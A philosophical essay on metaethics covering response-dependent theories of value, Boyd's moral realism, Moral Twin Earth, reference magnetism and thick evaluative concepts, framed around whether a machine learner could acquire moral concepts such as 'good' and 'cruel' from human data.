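His example, which Yates simplifies, takes place in a future where people reproduce by cloning and no longer attach moral importance to biological kinship. Ed is a clone of Ethan. They grew up apart, and neither knows of the connection. One day they share a taxi with a stranger called Bill, and Ed would get more out of talking to Bill. Which conversation would be better? We may feel some approval at the thought of Ed talking to his lost relative, and if "good" is tied to our responses, that conversation is the better one, and the people of the future have lost their feeling for kinship. But Railton also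 expects us to agree that from Ed's point of view it would be better to talk to Bill. A rigid account has no room for that second thought. Railton's equation therefore mentions a population:

A thing is good for population P if and only if it is disposed to cause moral approval in normal members of P in normal conditions.

Taste does vary in this way. According to the University of Delaware's *PTC tasting*, Fox (1932) was working with phenylthiocarbamide when a colleague complained that the dust in the air was bitter. Fox, who tasted nothing, had other colleagues try the compound, and found that some thought it strongly bitter and others tasteless. Shepard (1961), in *Phenylthiocarbamide Non-Tasting Among Congenital Athyrotic Cretins*, reported that about 70% of white North Americans were tasters, and described non-tasting as probably a recessive trait, one that appears only in people who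 inherit it from both parents. Scienceline reports that a single receptor gene controls the difference and generally comes in two versions, only one of which lets people taste the compound. The gene is called TAS2R38.

Phenylthiocarbamide is bitter for tasters and not for non-tasters, and there seems to be nothing more to find out about whether it is bitter. A learner that gave one answer for everyone would do badly. Suppose people rate bitterness from 0 to 10, and every taster says 8 and every non-taster says 0. If 70% of people are tasters, the average is 0.7 × 8 = 5.6, which matches nobody's experience. To predict ratings well, the learner has to identify the two groups and which one each person belongs to.

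Suppose the non-tasting version of the gene spread until nobody could taste the compound. On a rigid account, the compound would still be bitter, and all humans would be failing to notice. It seems more natural to say that it had stopped being bitter for anybody, and nobody would say that humanity had deteriorated.

Yates points out that if one treats cruelty in the same way, cruelty to animals is good for any population whose normal members approve of it. Sean Holland finds this unacceptable. But he also uses a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth to argue that rigid accounts fail, so he gives up the dispositional theory of value altogether. Mark LeBar replies with a dilemma about people whose temperament leads them to make different moral judgements from ours. If the difference in temperament does not justify their judgements, their disagreement does not threaten ours. If it does,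 insisting that value means what *we* respond to is chauvinistic.

Railton's case is persuasive partly because it concerns kinship. If Ed and Ethan don't care about being related, it is hard to say who loses anything when they sit in silence. But if people stop minding cruelty to a dog, the dog still gets hurt, and it was never a member of the population whose approval counts. Perhaps some value concepts are relative to a population and others are not. A learner would then have to distinguish the two kinds, and it couldn't do so from a set of ratings for "good" and "cruel", because they apply differently only in cases where the population has changed.

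### Causing a reaction and deserving it

A jury may dislike a defendant because he mumbles and won't look at them. Another jury might well have disliked him too, but he has done nothing to deserve it, and none of the equations so far includes a condition that the response be deserved.

John McDowell put it at the centre of the best-known comparison between values and secondary qualities. In "Values and Secondary Qualities" (1985) he argued that values, like colours, can be real although nobody could understand them without reference to human responses. He then drew attention to a difference. A red thing is such as to look red to us. A virtue, in the passage quoted by Patkowski (2014), in *Does McDowell's Sensibility Theory Lead to an Unacceptable Relativism?*, is "not merely such as to elicit the appropriate 'attitude'" but such as to *merit* it. One might write:

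An act is cruel if and only if it merits the response that people have to cruelty.

Saying that an act merits a response means that there are good reasons to feel that way about it. Patkowski gives two motives for adding the word "merits". First, as Wright also found, the conditions for judging character well are much harder to list than the conditions for seeing colours accurately. Second, if every reaction that normal people had in normal conditions were correct, nobody could criticise those reactions, and moral argument often consists of such criticism.

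David Wiggins defends an account of the same family, in which an evaluative word appears on both sides of the equation:

A thing is good if and only if it makes a certain kind of approval appropriate.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents Wiggins's view, it clarifies how evaluative ideas are related to one another. It does not reduce goodness to psychology, and Wiggins doesn't intend it to. On this view, when people argue over whether an act is wrong, they are arguing over whether it calls for the response.

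McDowell said more about whose responses count in an exchange with Dan López de Sa about J. L. Mackie's argument that objective values would be queer things, because recognising one would have to supply a motive to pursue it. López de Sa (2006), in *Values vs. secondary qualities*, argued that McDowell could vindicate the reality of values or answer Mackie, but not both. If "value" is tied to our responses as they actually are, then in some possible worlds we are different and good things do not motivate us. The link between value and motive, which Mackie took to be necessary, would then be contingent.

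In *Response to Dan López de Sa* (2006), McDowell accepts the rigid reading but denies that it is a problem for the account. He argues that Mackie's target was the idea that a value moves people who *recognise* it, and that nobody held that it also moves people who are blind to it. In both the account of value and the link to motives, "we" means us as we are, including whatever capacities let us respond rationally to value. A world where we lack those capacities no more threatens values than a world where our eyes are insensitive to wavelength threatens colours. McDowell adds that the account must not imply that our view of what is valuable is already fully correct, since it is "a work in progress".

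He holds a set of capacities fixed, which gives him a better answer to Blackburn than plain rigidification does. On his account, people who come to approve of cruelty have lost a capacity that we have, and people who came to condemn slavery were using their capacities better than their grandparents did. This allows for both deterioration and progress, whereas holding our present reactions fixed makes every departure from them a mistake.

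A learner would have trouble telling the two apart, because opinion shifts in both cases and a graph of approval against time might look the same. McDowell's description of the capacities doesn't help, because he describes them as "whatever capacities are needed" to recognise value, and Wright's substantiality test excludes that kind of specification. This needn't be a problem for McDowell, who was not trying to define value in other terms.

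The learner also cannot rely on people eventually agreeing. McDowell maintains that one person can be right about an ethical question while another, without being at fault, never sees the force of the argument.

Patkowski thinks that merit ultimately rests on dispositions that people share, some across the species and some within a culture, and concludes that McDowell is committed to a form of relativism. If so, merit is less elusive than it looks, because a learner could find a community's standards in how its members correct one another. McDowell rejects this relativism and defends a truth that is not just truth for us.

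Cuneo (2001), in *Are Moral Qualities Response-dependent?*, takes McDowell to be saying that moral qualities are dispositions to elicit merited responses. Cuneo finds several prominent objections to this view inconclusive, but rejects it on other grounds and urges moral realists to defend a "primary account" of moral qualities instead. Such an account would class wrongness with shape, and would remove the first premise of the objection to the convergence argument. Millgram, in *Moral Values, Secondary Qualities, and Paint*, gives a different argument against the analogy between values and colours. Painting a red thing green changes how people respond to it, and also makes it green. If values worked like colours, changing how people respond to an act in a similar way should change its value too. A press officer who calls a massacre a "clearance operation" changes how people respond to it,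 but most of us would say that he has hidden the wrong without making it any less bad.

McDowell's own distinction handles the press officer case, since a massacre merits horror under any name. But it leaves the learner with a question that prediction can't settle. Suppose a system could predict how each person would react to any act, including what they would say after hearing every argument about it. It could predict that people would call the jury's dislike unfair, and how they would defend that criticism. At least on McDowell's view, whether the criticism is merited would still be open, because the predictions would be equally accurate either way.

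A machine might still be able to learn the concept. Children also have only the acts they see and other people's reactions and arguments to learn from, and most of them learn what cruelty is. McDowell describes a moral upbringing as learning to see situations as giving reasons to act. But on his account, values are tied to an exercise of human sensibility, and a child presumably brings some of that sensibility to its upbringing. For example, children mind being hurt and often mind when others are hurt. Whether a learner without such feelings could learn the same pattern from the same lessons is partly an empirical question.

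### What a learner needs on each account

Rigidification can be combined with most of the other accounts, and Vallentyne reads Lewis as combining it with his own. The table lists it separately because it adds a separate requirement for the data.

| Account | What a learner needs | Do records of human behaviour contain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Actual responses (Hume, Prinz) | Statistics of people's reactions, including how they vary | Mostly, although people record what they say more fully than what they feel |
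| Idealised responses (Lewis) | Counterfactual reactions: what people would want to want if they had fully imagined the thing | In part, from people who came to know the thing well; the learner must extrapolate to everyone else |
| Idealised reasoning (Smith) | The principles of reason that support moral conclusions, if there are any | They contain people's attempts to state such principles, but a good enough reasoner might not need the records |
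| Rigidified responses | The reactions of today's humans, as a fixed reference for all times | Yes, if the learner can separate them from older and later reactions |
| Responses relative to a population (Railton) | Separate statistics for each population, and the population that a given claim is about | Unevenly, since some populations have written far more than others |
| Merited responses (McDowell, Wiggins) | A standard for which reactions a thing deserves | They contain people's arguments about merit, but predicting those arguments perfectly leaves open who is right |

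## Thought experiments on whether moral terms name natural kinds

If McDowell is right, a system could predict everything people say in a moral argument without being able to identify which side had the better case. Richard Boyd, a philosopher of science, treated goodness as a natural kind and thought that ordinary facts settle most moral arguments, much as facts about metals settle whether a ring is gold. If he was right, the world has a structure that could lead very different learners to the same concept of good, and the convergence argument depends on such a structure.

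### Goodness as a cluster of human goods

Boyd (1988), in *How to Be a Moral Realist*, takes biological species as a model. No single feature makes an animal a dog, since some dogs have three legs, some have no hair and some never bark. But the usual features occur together far too often for chance, because dogs breed with other dogs, which spreads the same genes through the population. Boyd calls this sort of kind a homeostatic property cluster, after the processes that keep a body's temperature steady. It consists of a family of properties that tend to occur together, plus whatever keeps them together. Some of the properties may directly make the others more likely, or an underlying process may maintain them all. Knowing what belongs to the cluster must also help us explain and predict things.

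People have to discover what belongs in such a cluster, because no definition of the word settles it. They also have to accept that its boundaries are vague. A population halfway through splitting into two species does not clearly belong to either, and a biologist who drew a sharp line through it would hide a fact about how evolution works. Boyd's other example is health. Medical research can show that a seemingly harmless condition is unhealthy, but it cannot always determine which of two patients is healthier.

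Boyd thinks that goodness works in the same way. People need medical care, love and friendship, work with others, some control over their own lives, art and play. These goods support one another, at least in moderation. Friends help a sick person recover, for instance, and a healthy person finds it easier to keep friends. Mutual respect, democracy, education and rules of courtesy help keep the goods together. Meeting one person's needs also tends to help others meet theirs. On his view, moral goodness is the whole cluster of goods and the mechanisms that unite them, and an act is good to the extent that it promotes the goods or strengthens those mechanisms.

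Boyd compares this to designing a car. Economy, performance and durability conflict if an engineer pushes one too far, but better engineering can improve all three. Much of the evidence about goodness comes from history. People could not have understood how democracy supports other goods before some societies had tried limited forms of it, and Boyd thinks they could see how deeply wrong slavery was only after that.

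The theory also explains why rival moral theories give the same verdict on most real cases. One theory may give more weight to freedom and another to comfort, but if freedom and comfort usually occur together, both theories will support the same policies. Their verdicts differ in the contrived cases that philosophers invent, where one occurs without the other. Similarly, a machine that had found the cluster but weighed its parts differently from us would presumably match our judgments in ordinary cases, and we might not notice the difference until something unusual happened.

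Boyd offers this account as a worked example to show that moral realism is defensible, and admits that it depends on optimistic assumptions about human nature. He does not measure whether human goods cluster. He also concentrates on "good" and leaves obligation and justice aside, so he says little directly about "wrong" or "cruel".

### How a word comes to name a kind

Suppose a learner studied statistics from every country and found one factor on which places with long lives, little violence and good schools all scored highly. It might have found Boyd's cluster. But we would need some reason to think that "good" names that factor before concluding that the learner had found *goodness*.

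Boyd's reason comes from a theory about words such as "water". Hilary Putnam supported this theory in the 1970s with a thought experiment. Twin Earth is just like Earth, except that the clear liquid in its rivers and taps, which people there call "water", is a different compound, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets would have described the liquid in the same way. Putnam concluded that their words still named different things, ours H₂O and theirs XYZ. If a visitor from Earth says "water is H₂O" and a local says "water is XYZ", they are not contradicting each other. Once they learned the chemistry of both liquids, they would see that they had been talking about different things and stop arguing.

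According to Boyd, a word names a kind if causal processes tend, over time, to make what people say with the word approximately true of that kind. Philosophers call this causal regulation. For water, these processes include recognising clear cases, teaching one another true things about it and deferring to chemists about the rest. On this view, people can refer to a kind despite large errors in their theories. Newton's followers were talking about mass, although they were badly wrong about space and time.

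Boyd cites translation as evidence that human goods regulate the use of "good". We identify the moral words of a foreign language by looking for the ones its speakers use to discuss human benefit and harm. One might object that moral language has often served the powerful, as talk of the divine right of kings served kings in the sixteenth century. Boyd replies that the doctrine would have persuaded nobody unless talk of rights was usually related to other people's needs.

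### Moral Twin Earth

In the early 1990s Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons built a moral version of Putnam's case to show that "right" does not work like "water". *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step* (Horgan and Timmons 1996) tells a similar story about Martians.

1. Suppose that what regulates the word "right" on Earth is a property that some consequentialist theory describes, so that an act's rightness depends on its outcome.
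2. On Moral Twin Earth people also have a word "right". They use it as we do, to judge acts and to decide what to do. But the property that regulates it is one that a deontological theory describes, and such a theory puts certain duties ahead of outcomes.
3. Neither population has made a mistake about the facts, and further reflection would not bring them together.
4. If "right" works like "water", our word names one property and theirs names another.
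5. Suppose a visitor from Earth says that it would be right to break a promise in order to help five strangers, and a local says that it would not. By step 4, both may be speaking the truth, and they are not disagreeing.
6. But they do seem to be disagreeing. We would translate the local's word as "right", and we would expect the two of them to argue.
7. So "right" does not work like "water".

Step 6 is persuasive because the two people use the word to decide what to do. If they had to decide together whether to break the promise, only one of them could get their way, and it would not help to explain that different properties regulate their words. The local might accept the explanation and still insist on keeping the promise, whereas people arguing about water would stop once they learned that their words referred to different substances.

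Horgan and Timmons call Boyd's theory chauvinistic because it builds human moral standards into the meaning of moral words. They see the same fault in theories that define belief and desire by the details of human psychology. Such theories would wrongly deny that a Martian whose mind worked a little differently had beliefs.

The difficulty may also arise between two humans. Putnam described a colleague, whom Horgan and Timmons identify as Robert Nozick, who thought all government welfare spending morally impermissible and even the public school system wrong. Both men had thought hard about this, and Horgan and Timmons doubt that more thinking would have led them to agree. If different properties regulated their use of "wrong", Boyd's theory implies that they meant different things by it and were not really disagreeing about schools.

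Horgan and Timmons argue that one cannot avoid this by letting the word mean whatever fits the platitudes everybody accepts, such as that one ought not to do what is wrong, all things considered. They argue that such platitudes do not pin down any particular property, because they connect moral words with one another but leave open which acts the words cover.

Boyd had already considered something like the Putnam case. In an addendum to the essay, he imagines that human goods form two or more stable clusters, each of which neglects some goods in a way we would find unacceptable. Growing up in one sort of community would also make people feel some needs more strongly than others, so neither side could simply adopt the other's arrangement. Boyd concedes that this would refute moral realism as he defines it and require us to treat "good" as ambiguous. But each community would still be talking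 about something real that did not depend on its theories.

Neil Sinhababu thinks the problem can arise within a single community. In *One-Person Moral Twin Earth Cases* (2018), he points out that we know what water is if we know that H₂O regulates our concept of water, but we can know what regulates our concept of rightness without knowing which acts are right. Suppose psychologists discovered that we call acts right when they hold groups together. We could accept the finding and still ask whether it is right to expel an unpopular child from a school for the sake of harmony.

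Horgan and Timmons treat our reaction to Moral Twin Earth as evidence about meaning, as linguists treat a speaker's sense of what is grammatical, and they accept that other evidence could outweigh it. In *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*, they defend the reaction against Jorn Sonderholm's attempt to explain it away. But Wisdom (2021), in *A dose of reality for moral twin earth*, notes that nobody had tested the argument's core assumption in nearly thirty years of replies.

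Väyrynen (2018), in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, argues that Boyd's theory was never vulnerable to the argument, because it puts an epistemic constraint on reference. A property is the reference of "right" only if it causes people to say "right" and what they say tends towards the truth about it. Step 2 of the argument is only that a property regulates the twins' word, and we may not be entitled to assume that it does so in Boyd's demanding sense.

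### The same case against response-dependence

Sean Holland used Moral Twin Earth against a different target, rigidified dispositional accounts, which tie value to the responses people actually have now. In Yates's slightly altered version of Holland's case, people on Earth judge acts good only if the agent acts from duty, while people on Twin Earth judge acts good only if they have good consequences. If a shopkeeper gives honest change purely to keep his customers, his honesty has good consequences but does not come from duty, so the Twin Earth word "good" applies to it and ours does not.

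On a rigid account, each population's moral word refers to what that population actually approves of. We and the twins would then be talking about different properties and could not disagree about the shopkeeper, just as we could not disagree with descendants who approved of cruelty. Yet our dispute with the twins looks exactly like the one between Kantians and consequentialists on Earth, which we take to be a real disagreement.

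LeBar replies to this argument with a dilemma about temperament. He starts from the principle that there can be no moral difference without some non-moral difference, and takes that non-moral difference between the planets to be one of temperament. He also suspects that our reaction to the case is unreliable, because we judge the twins using responses they do not have.

If the twins' temperament justifies their judgements, LeBar gives up the rigid account as chauvinistic, so he has defended response-dependence in general but not the version Holland attacked. If he says their temperament does not justify their judgements, he needs a standard for when a temperament justifies a judgement, and taking that standard from our own approval would be circular.

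*Problems for moral twin earth arguments* suggests a different reply to Holland's argument. The argument works against accounts that make moral value depend directly on responses, but not against an account on which responses determine what counts as harm and benefit. Perhaps "harm" means what people are disposed to avoid, and "wrong" has a further meaning that refers to harm. The twins might then share the concept of wrongness even though different things harm them.

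Boyd's realism and rigidified response-dependence are different accounts of what value is, but Moral Twin Earth raises the same problem for both. On each account, facts about a community determine which property its moral words name. We therefore can't use the thought experiment to show which account is correct.

### Properties that attract reference

Many realists accept that the twins disagree and look for a theory on which both populations' words name the same property. Mark van Roojen, and later Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson, appeal to David Lewis's idea of reference magnetism. People apply any word to a limited number of things, and many properties fit those uses about equally well. Our uses of "dog" so far fit the property of being a dog, but they also fit the property of being either a dog born before 2200 or a cat born afterwards. We plainly mean the first property, and Lewis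 explains this by saying it is more natural, meaning roughly that it marks a real similarity. On this view, a word names the property that best combines naturalness with fit to how people use the word.

This could help the realist. Suppose that on Earth our judgements about what is right match property *A* in 90 cases out of 100 and property *B* in 80, and that on Twin Earth the figures are reversed. If only fit mattered, our word would name *A* and theirs *B*. Now suppose that *B* is more natural, and that this counts for as much as 15 matching cases. *B* then scores 80 + 15 = 95 on Earth, against 90 for *A*, and 90 + 15 = 105 on Twin Earth, against 80 for *A*. Both words name *B*, so the two populations really disagree, and we are wrong about twice as many cases as they are.

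It is hard to explain why any moral property should be especially natural. If naturalness means closeness to fundamental physics, rightness seems no more natural than the other properties that "right" might refer to. Van Roojen suggests that what counts as natural may depend on the field of inquiry, as species are natural categories in biology but not in physics. A moral property could then qualify more easily, but its naturalness might make it the referent only of words used by people already engaged in moral inquiry.

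*Moral Sentimentalism* denies that moral properties are natural in the required sense. It argues that moral truths are "response-enabled", which it distinguishes from "response-dependent". The facts that make it wrong to torture people for pleasure include nothing about our emotions, and torture would still be wrong if our emotions changed. But nothing in nature makes those facts stand out as a group, so our emotions have to pick them out. If that is true, even a property that does not depend on human responses could be hard to find without those responses.

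In a solo paper, Dunaway discusses another consequence of realism about "ought". If the word could easily have named something slightly different, some people would then have had false beliefs about their obligations. So even when we rightly believe that we ought to keep a promise, for example, we might not know it. If magnetism in particular is true, people can name a property and still be wrong about it, as the figures for Earth show.

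In *Normative Reference Magnets*, Williams explains the stability of "wrong" without supposing that wrongness is natural. He combines radical interpretation, which works out what thinkers mean by finding the interpretation that makes the best sense of them, with assumptions about what it is in fact reasonable to do. If, for example, it is reasonable to blame people only for wrong acts, then an interpreter has reason to take the concept a community uses to decide whom to blame as the concept of wrongness, even if the community applies it rather badly.

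### Disagreement without shared meaning

David Plunkett and Tim Sundell deny that disagreement shows shared meaning. People who mean different things by a word can still disagree about how to use it. For example, a prize committee might argue about whether a graphic memoir is a novel. One member uses "novel" for any long narrative in book form, and another only for fiction in prose. Each says something true in their own sense of the word, but they still have something to argue about, because the book can win only if the committee adopts the wider sense. Plunkett and Sundell call this kind of dispute a metalinguistic negotiation.

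The argument about the promise might be of the same kind. If both populations use the word "right" to settle what to do, they have good reason to argue about which acts it should cover. In *Moral Kombat*, Elliott and Isserow (2024) also deny that disagreement requires shared meaning, and they use this point to defend analytic naturalism, the view that moral words can be defined in terms of natural facts.

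This reply saves Boyd's theory from the thought experiment, but it makes it harder to tell by talking to a machine whether it shares our moral concepts. If two parties can argue sincerely and at length about what is right while using "right" for different properties, then a fluent moral argument does not show that they have the same concept.

### Whether there could be other concepts of "ought"

In *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017), Matti Eklund considers what would follow if we and the twins did have different concepts. Suppose the twins' word is "ought\*". They use it to decide what to do, exactly as we use "ought", but it applies to different acts. Each population then does the acts its own word applies to, and neither misdescribes anything.

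We cannot settle which concept to use by asking which one we ought to use, because that question already uses our own concept. Perhaps we ought to use "ought", but the twins can ask which concept they ought\* to use and get the opposite answer. Eklund thinks this is a problem for anybody who wants reality itself to favour some ways of acting over others, since a world that contains both properties, equally real, does not seem to favour either.

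Eklund explores a possible solution, on which a concept's role in deciding what to do determines what it refers to. Any two concepts with the same role would then name the same property, and "ought\*" as described would be impossible. One would still have to explain how a role determines which property a concept names, and why it is that property rather than another.

Sharon Street argued that if other communities' evaluative words could have named different properties, no standard independent of everyone's attitudes decides whose sense of "good" is better. Timothy Williamson answers that two communities using "good" for different properties might still both be stating truths that do not depend on anybody's mind. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) agrees, but argues that someone who knew every fact about what we ought to do and what we "ought-twin" to do would still have to decide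 which to do.

### A learner that feels nothing

Boyd would expect a machine to be able to learn what goodness is by studying the medical records, diaries and household accounts of a million people, even if it had no feelings about any of them. He thinks most people find out how others are doing through sympathy, which also makes them care, so somebody without sympathy usually understands morality less well. But he allows that a mind could use a powerful theory of human psychology instead, as he suspects some con artists do. He also says that a nonhuman mind could understand the facts about moral goodness and be "entirely indifferent to them in choosing how to act".

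This contradicts the strong claim, since the machine learns the concept, but it gives little support to the convergence argument. The machine learned about goodness from facts about what people need, and photographs of dogs and trees contain few such facts. Boyd's realism therefore does not refute the weak claim, even though it rejects the idea that approval determines what is good. The objection only has to refer to "human needs" instead of "human responses".

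*Good on Twin Earth*, a realist's reply to Horgan and Timmons, calls their argument mistaken but a serious challenge. It describes the argument as a defence of noncognitivism, the view that moral judgements express attitudes and do not describe facts. On that view, a machine that tracked Boyd's cluster perfectly but never used that information in making decisions would know a lot about human welfare without making moral judgements. A machine that used some word to settle what to do and to criticise others might be making moral judgements, and disagreeing with ours, even if it classified nearly all acts differently from us.

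If reference magnetism is correct, the machine might refer to the right property without having human feelings, provided it uses the word in roughly the right way. Deep networks also tend to find simple solutions, which might help if the natural property is simple to represent. But nobody has shown that what is natural for ethics is simple for a network. If *Moral Sentimentalism* is right that the relevant facts do not stand out in nature, the machine would probably miss them unless it learned from people who had the emotions.

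On Eklund's picture, the machine could be accurate about everything, including how to apply both "ought" and "ought\*", and still use only "ought\*" to choose its actions. Testing whether it could label acts as we do would not reveal this.

### Poison, food and disgust

It would be a mistake to treat natural kinds and response-dependence as exclusive alternatives. Dark chocolate can kill a small dog in an amount that does its owner no harm, because dogs break down one of its ingredients, theobromine, much more slowly than people do. So chocolate is poisonous for dogs and not for us. "Poisonous" is relative to a species, and we can even write a basic equation for it:

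A substance is poisonous for humans if and only if it would make normal humans seriously ill in ordinary amounts.

Whether something is poisonous depends on a human response, illness, and not on people's opinions. Many Europeans once wrongly thought that tomatoes were poisonous. A learner could discover this mistake from human biology, or from records of who ate what and who fell ill, but not from the chemistry of tomatoes alone.

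A term can have more than one discoverable basis. Cyanide and botulinum toxin are both poisonous, but cyanide stops cells from using oxygen and botulinum toxin paralyses muscles, so they have little in common apart from the harm they do to us. "Nutritious" is closer to Boyd's model. Nutrients often depend on one another, as when vitamin D helps the body absorb calcium, and a learner could find that pattern by studying how bodies work. On Boyd's account, goodness is also relative to human needs and still discoverable.

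A reaction may also be a natural kind. Disgust has a characteristic facial expression, and it usually brings nausea and an urge to get away. If something in the nervous system keeps these together, disgust is a homeostatic cluster, and a learner could discover it by studying people, much as it discovers dogs by studying pictures. The things that disgust us vary widely, from rotten meat to certain kinds of betrayal. If cruelty works in the same way, a learner could find a natural kind in people's reactions to cruel acts, even if it found none in the acts themselves.

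## Arguments from thick concepts and shapelessness

If cruel acts had nothing in common except how people react to them, someone who did not understand those reactions should struggle to tell which acts are cruel. McDowell (1981) builds an argument on this thought by imagining a fairly close-knit community with its own conception of some virtue, and an outsider who wants to predict which acts its members will apply the word for that virtue to. The outsider can watch as many examples as he likes, but he must make his predictions without the community's sense of what is admirable.

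McDowell was arguing against R. M. Hare and J. L. Mackie, who both denied that there are values in the world for us to detect. As he describes their view, a person who calls an act cruel detects some ordinary feature of it and also takes an attitude to that feature, and philosophers can separate, or "disentangle", the two. Applied to "cruel", the argument in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* runs roughly as follows:

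1. If we can disentangle "cruel" into an evaluation and a non-evaluative description that fits all and only cruel acts, then someone could learn which acts are cruel from the description, without understanding the evaluation.
2. Nobody can predict how people will apply "cruel" to new acts without understanding the evaluation.
3. So we cannot disentangle "cruel" in this way.

An example in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (Tsu 2012) makes the second premise plausible. An elderly man puts on colourful costumes and dances for his even older parents, and Chinese onlookers see an act of filial piety. A foreign visitor could watch the dance several times and notice everything the performances have in common without any idea why it is pious. He presumably couldn't say which other acts are pious either.

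### Sharing an outlook and understanding it

This version of the argument requires the outsider to *understand* the insiders' evaluation. *Shapelessness and the Thick* (Roberts 2011) sets out a version that requires him to *share* it, which is a much stronger requirement and probably a mistaken one. An atheist who has spent years reading the sermons and court records of seventeenth-century Boston could predict fairly well what people there would have called blasphemous. She could also extend the word to things they never met, such as a comic film about the life of Christ. She doesn't believe that anything is blasphemous, but she couldn't make these predictions without understanding what blasphemy meant to the people who did.

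If an outsider had to share the outlook, a machine would have to condemn cruelty before it could tell which acts are cruel. The strong claim would then hold, and a system with no attitudes would misjudge new cases however much it read. If understanding the outlook is enough, the machine needs a good model of what people care about, which it might get from text. The weak claim is consistent with both views.

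The second premise is that nobody can predict how we use "cruel" without understanding the evaluation. So if a machine does predict our use in new cases, either it understands the evaluation or the premise is false. Anyone who objects that such a machine doesn't really understand the evaluation must therefore reject the premise. Either way, the argument gives us no reason to expect the machine to fail.

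### Whether condemnation is part of the meaning

Philosophers have mostly used the disentangling argument in a dispute about what thick words mean. Some think that "cruel" combines a description with a simple evaluation such as "bad", while others think that no analysis can separate the two. Kirchin (2017), in *Thick Evaluation*, takes the second view and holds that thick concepts are as thoroughly evaluative as "good" and "bad", only more specific.

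Roberts thinks that the argument defeats just the simplest kind of analysis. Her example is "tactful":

An act is tactful if and only if it has feature T and is good because it has T.

Hare held that anyone who calls an act good because it has feature T must, to be consistent, call every other act with T good for the same reason. If so, the outsider only has to look for T. But a defender of the analysis can drop Hare's requirement. Simon Blackburn describes people who say "fat" with a sneer but don't sneer at Pavarotti, because his singing exempts him from their contempt. An outsider who could tell who was fat would still not know whom these people sneered at. Alternatively, the meaning of "tactful" may specify only that the relevant features concern other people's feelings, so that speakers have to use evaluation to identify the exact ones. Description and evaluation would then be separate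 parts of the meaning, but the outsider would still struggle to tell which acts were tactful.

Philippa Foot argued, by contrast, that a description can be enough to entail an evaluation. She thought that if an act causes offence by showing a lack of respect, it would be inconsistent to deny that it is rude, and that to call it rude is to condemn it. The usual reply uses "lewd", a word whose evaluation many people reject. Someone may agree that a dance is an overt sexual display without agreeing that there is anything bad about it. So either the description doesn't entail that the dance is lewd, or calling it lewd need not condemn it.

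That raises the question of whether the condemnation is part of the word's meaning. Saying "There is the door" can convey that somebody should leave, but the sentence doesn't mean that, and the speaker can add "but I am not saying you should leave" without contradiction. Linguists call what is conveyed this way a conversational implicature. If "cruel" conveys condemnation by conversational implicature, a speaker should be able to cancel it just as easily.

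Willemsen and Reuter (2021), in *Separating the evaluative from the descriptive*, tested this on English speakers. They recruited 868 people online, excluded 89 who failed a training exercise on the word "contradict", and assigned each of the remaining 779 to one of seven conditions. Participants read sentences in which a speaker said something and then took part of it back, such as "Amy is rude, but by that I am not saying something negative about Amy." They rated whether the speaker contradicted herself, from 1 (definitely not) to 9 (definitely yes).

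| What the speaker took back | Example | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a word's meaning | It is a couch, but not a piece of furniture | 7.33 |
| The evaluation in a negative thick word, used of behaviour | Amy's behaviour was rude | 7.29 |
| The evaluation in a negative thick word, used of character | Amy is rude | 7.21 |
| The evaluation in a positive thick word, used of character | Amy is friendly | 6.22 |
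| The evaluation in a positive thick word, used of behaviour | Amy's behaviour was friendly | 5.98 |
| An implicature that holds in most contexts | Zoe ate some of the cookies (so not all) | 3.04 |
| An implicature that depends on the occasion | The chocolate is good value (so let's buy it) | 2.70 |

Thick words were rated much closer to the couch example than to the cookies example. "Cruel" had the highest rating of the twelve thick words, 8.05 when the speaker applied it to behaviour. That was well above the 5.12 for "honest" and about the same as the 8.14 for a widow whose husband had not died. In all six pairs of opposites, the evaluation was harder to take back for the negative word than for the positive one.

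Willemsen and Reuter suggest that people can easily imagine somebody being too honest, but not somebody being so cruel that it was a good thing. Participants did take slightly longer over positive words, as one would expect if they were thinking of such cases. But the difference between positive and negative words also appeared when the sentence was about a person's character, and honesty as a lasting trait is hard to fault. Participants may also have disapproved of a speaker who insults somebody and then disowns the insult, and given her a high rating for that reason. If so, the figure for "cruel" overstates how firmly condemnation is part of the word's meaning. The study also left out words connected with religion and sexual morality, so it provides no evidence about "lewd".

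On this evidence, a system that used "cruel" as neutrally as "wet" would be misusing an English word, even if it applied the word to the right acts. It could probably learn from text that people use the word to condemn. Reuter, Baumgartner and Willemsen report in *Tracing thick and thin concepts through corpora* that the modifiers "truly" and "really" often bring out the evaluative side of an adjective. This helps to distinguish "courageous" from "narrow", and also from "sunny", which people only associate with something good. But a system could learn that "cruel" condemns without learning which acts to call cruel.

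### The shapelessness thesis

McDowell also offered an explanation for the outsider's failure, which is that there may be no ordinary feature for him to find. Philosophers call this shapelessness. The statement of the thesis by Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, comes to this:

The things an evaluative word covers are not united by any real similarity that we could state in non-evaluative terms to someone who didn't already understand the word. This holds whether or not the similarity is supposed to be part of the word's meaning.

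The things a word covers include possible cases as well as actual ones. The phrase "real similarity" excludes merely being on the same list, since any ten acts share the property of being on a list of those ten acts. The second sentence makes the thesis much stronger, since it rules out a discovery about cruelty like the discovery that water is H₂O. A thesis about meaning alone would hardly matter to a learner, which can use any regularity it finds. Väyrynen adds that a pattern too complex for people to state or even think about would still be a pattern, so it would not show that the thesis is true.

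Most philosophers accept that two acts cannot differ in cruelty unless they differ in some other way, which is called supervenience. McDowell pointed out that supervenience doesn't guarantee a pattern, since each difference in cruelty might go with a different sort of difference in the facts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), it does guarantee a set of enormously long generalisations, joined by "or" and full of irrelevant detail, but neither defenders nor critics of moral principles would count these as principles.

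Roberts asks what else somebody has to believe who thinks that description and evaluation are inseparable in a word like "tactful". She finds three commitments:

- The word applies to an act because of features of a certain sort. We may be able to describe the sort roughly, but no non-evaluative pattern fits tactful acts exactly.
- Those features make the act tactful, and not simply good. To call it tactful is already to evaluate it, and whether tact was a good thing on that occasion is a further question.
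- We have to judge case by case which features make an act tactful, because no principle settles it in advance.

Interrupting someone is usually tactless, but it can be tactful if the speaker is about to make an embarrassing mistake. Roberts argues that, on this view, two acts could be alike in all their own features and still differ in how tactful they are because of their surroundings. Only a description of the whole world would be certain to settle whether an act is tactful. A designer who gave a machine a fixed list of facts to check could then never be sure the list was long enough.

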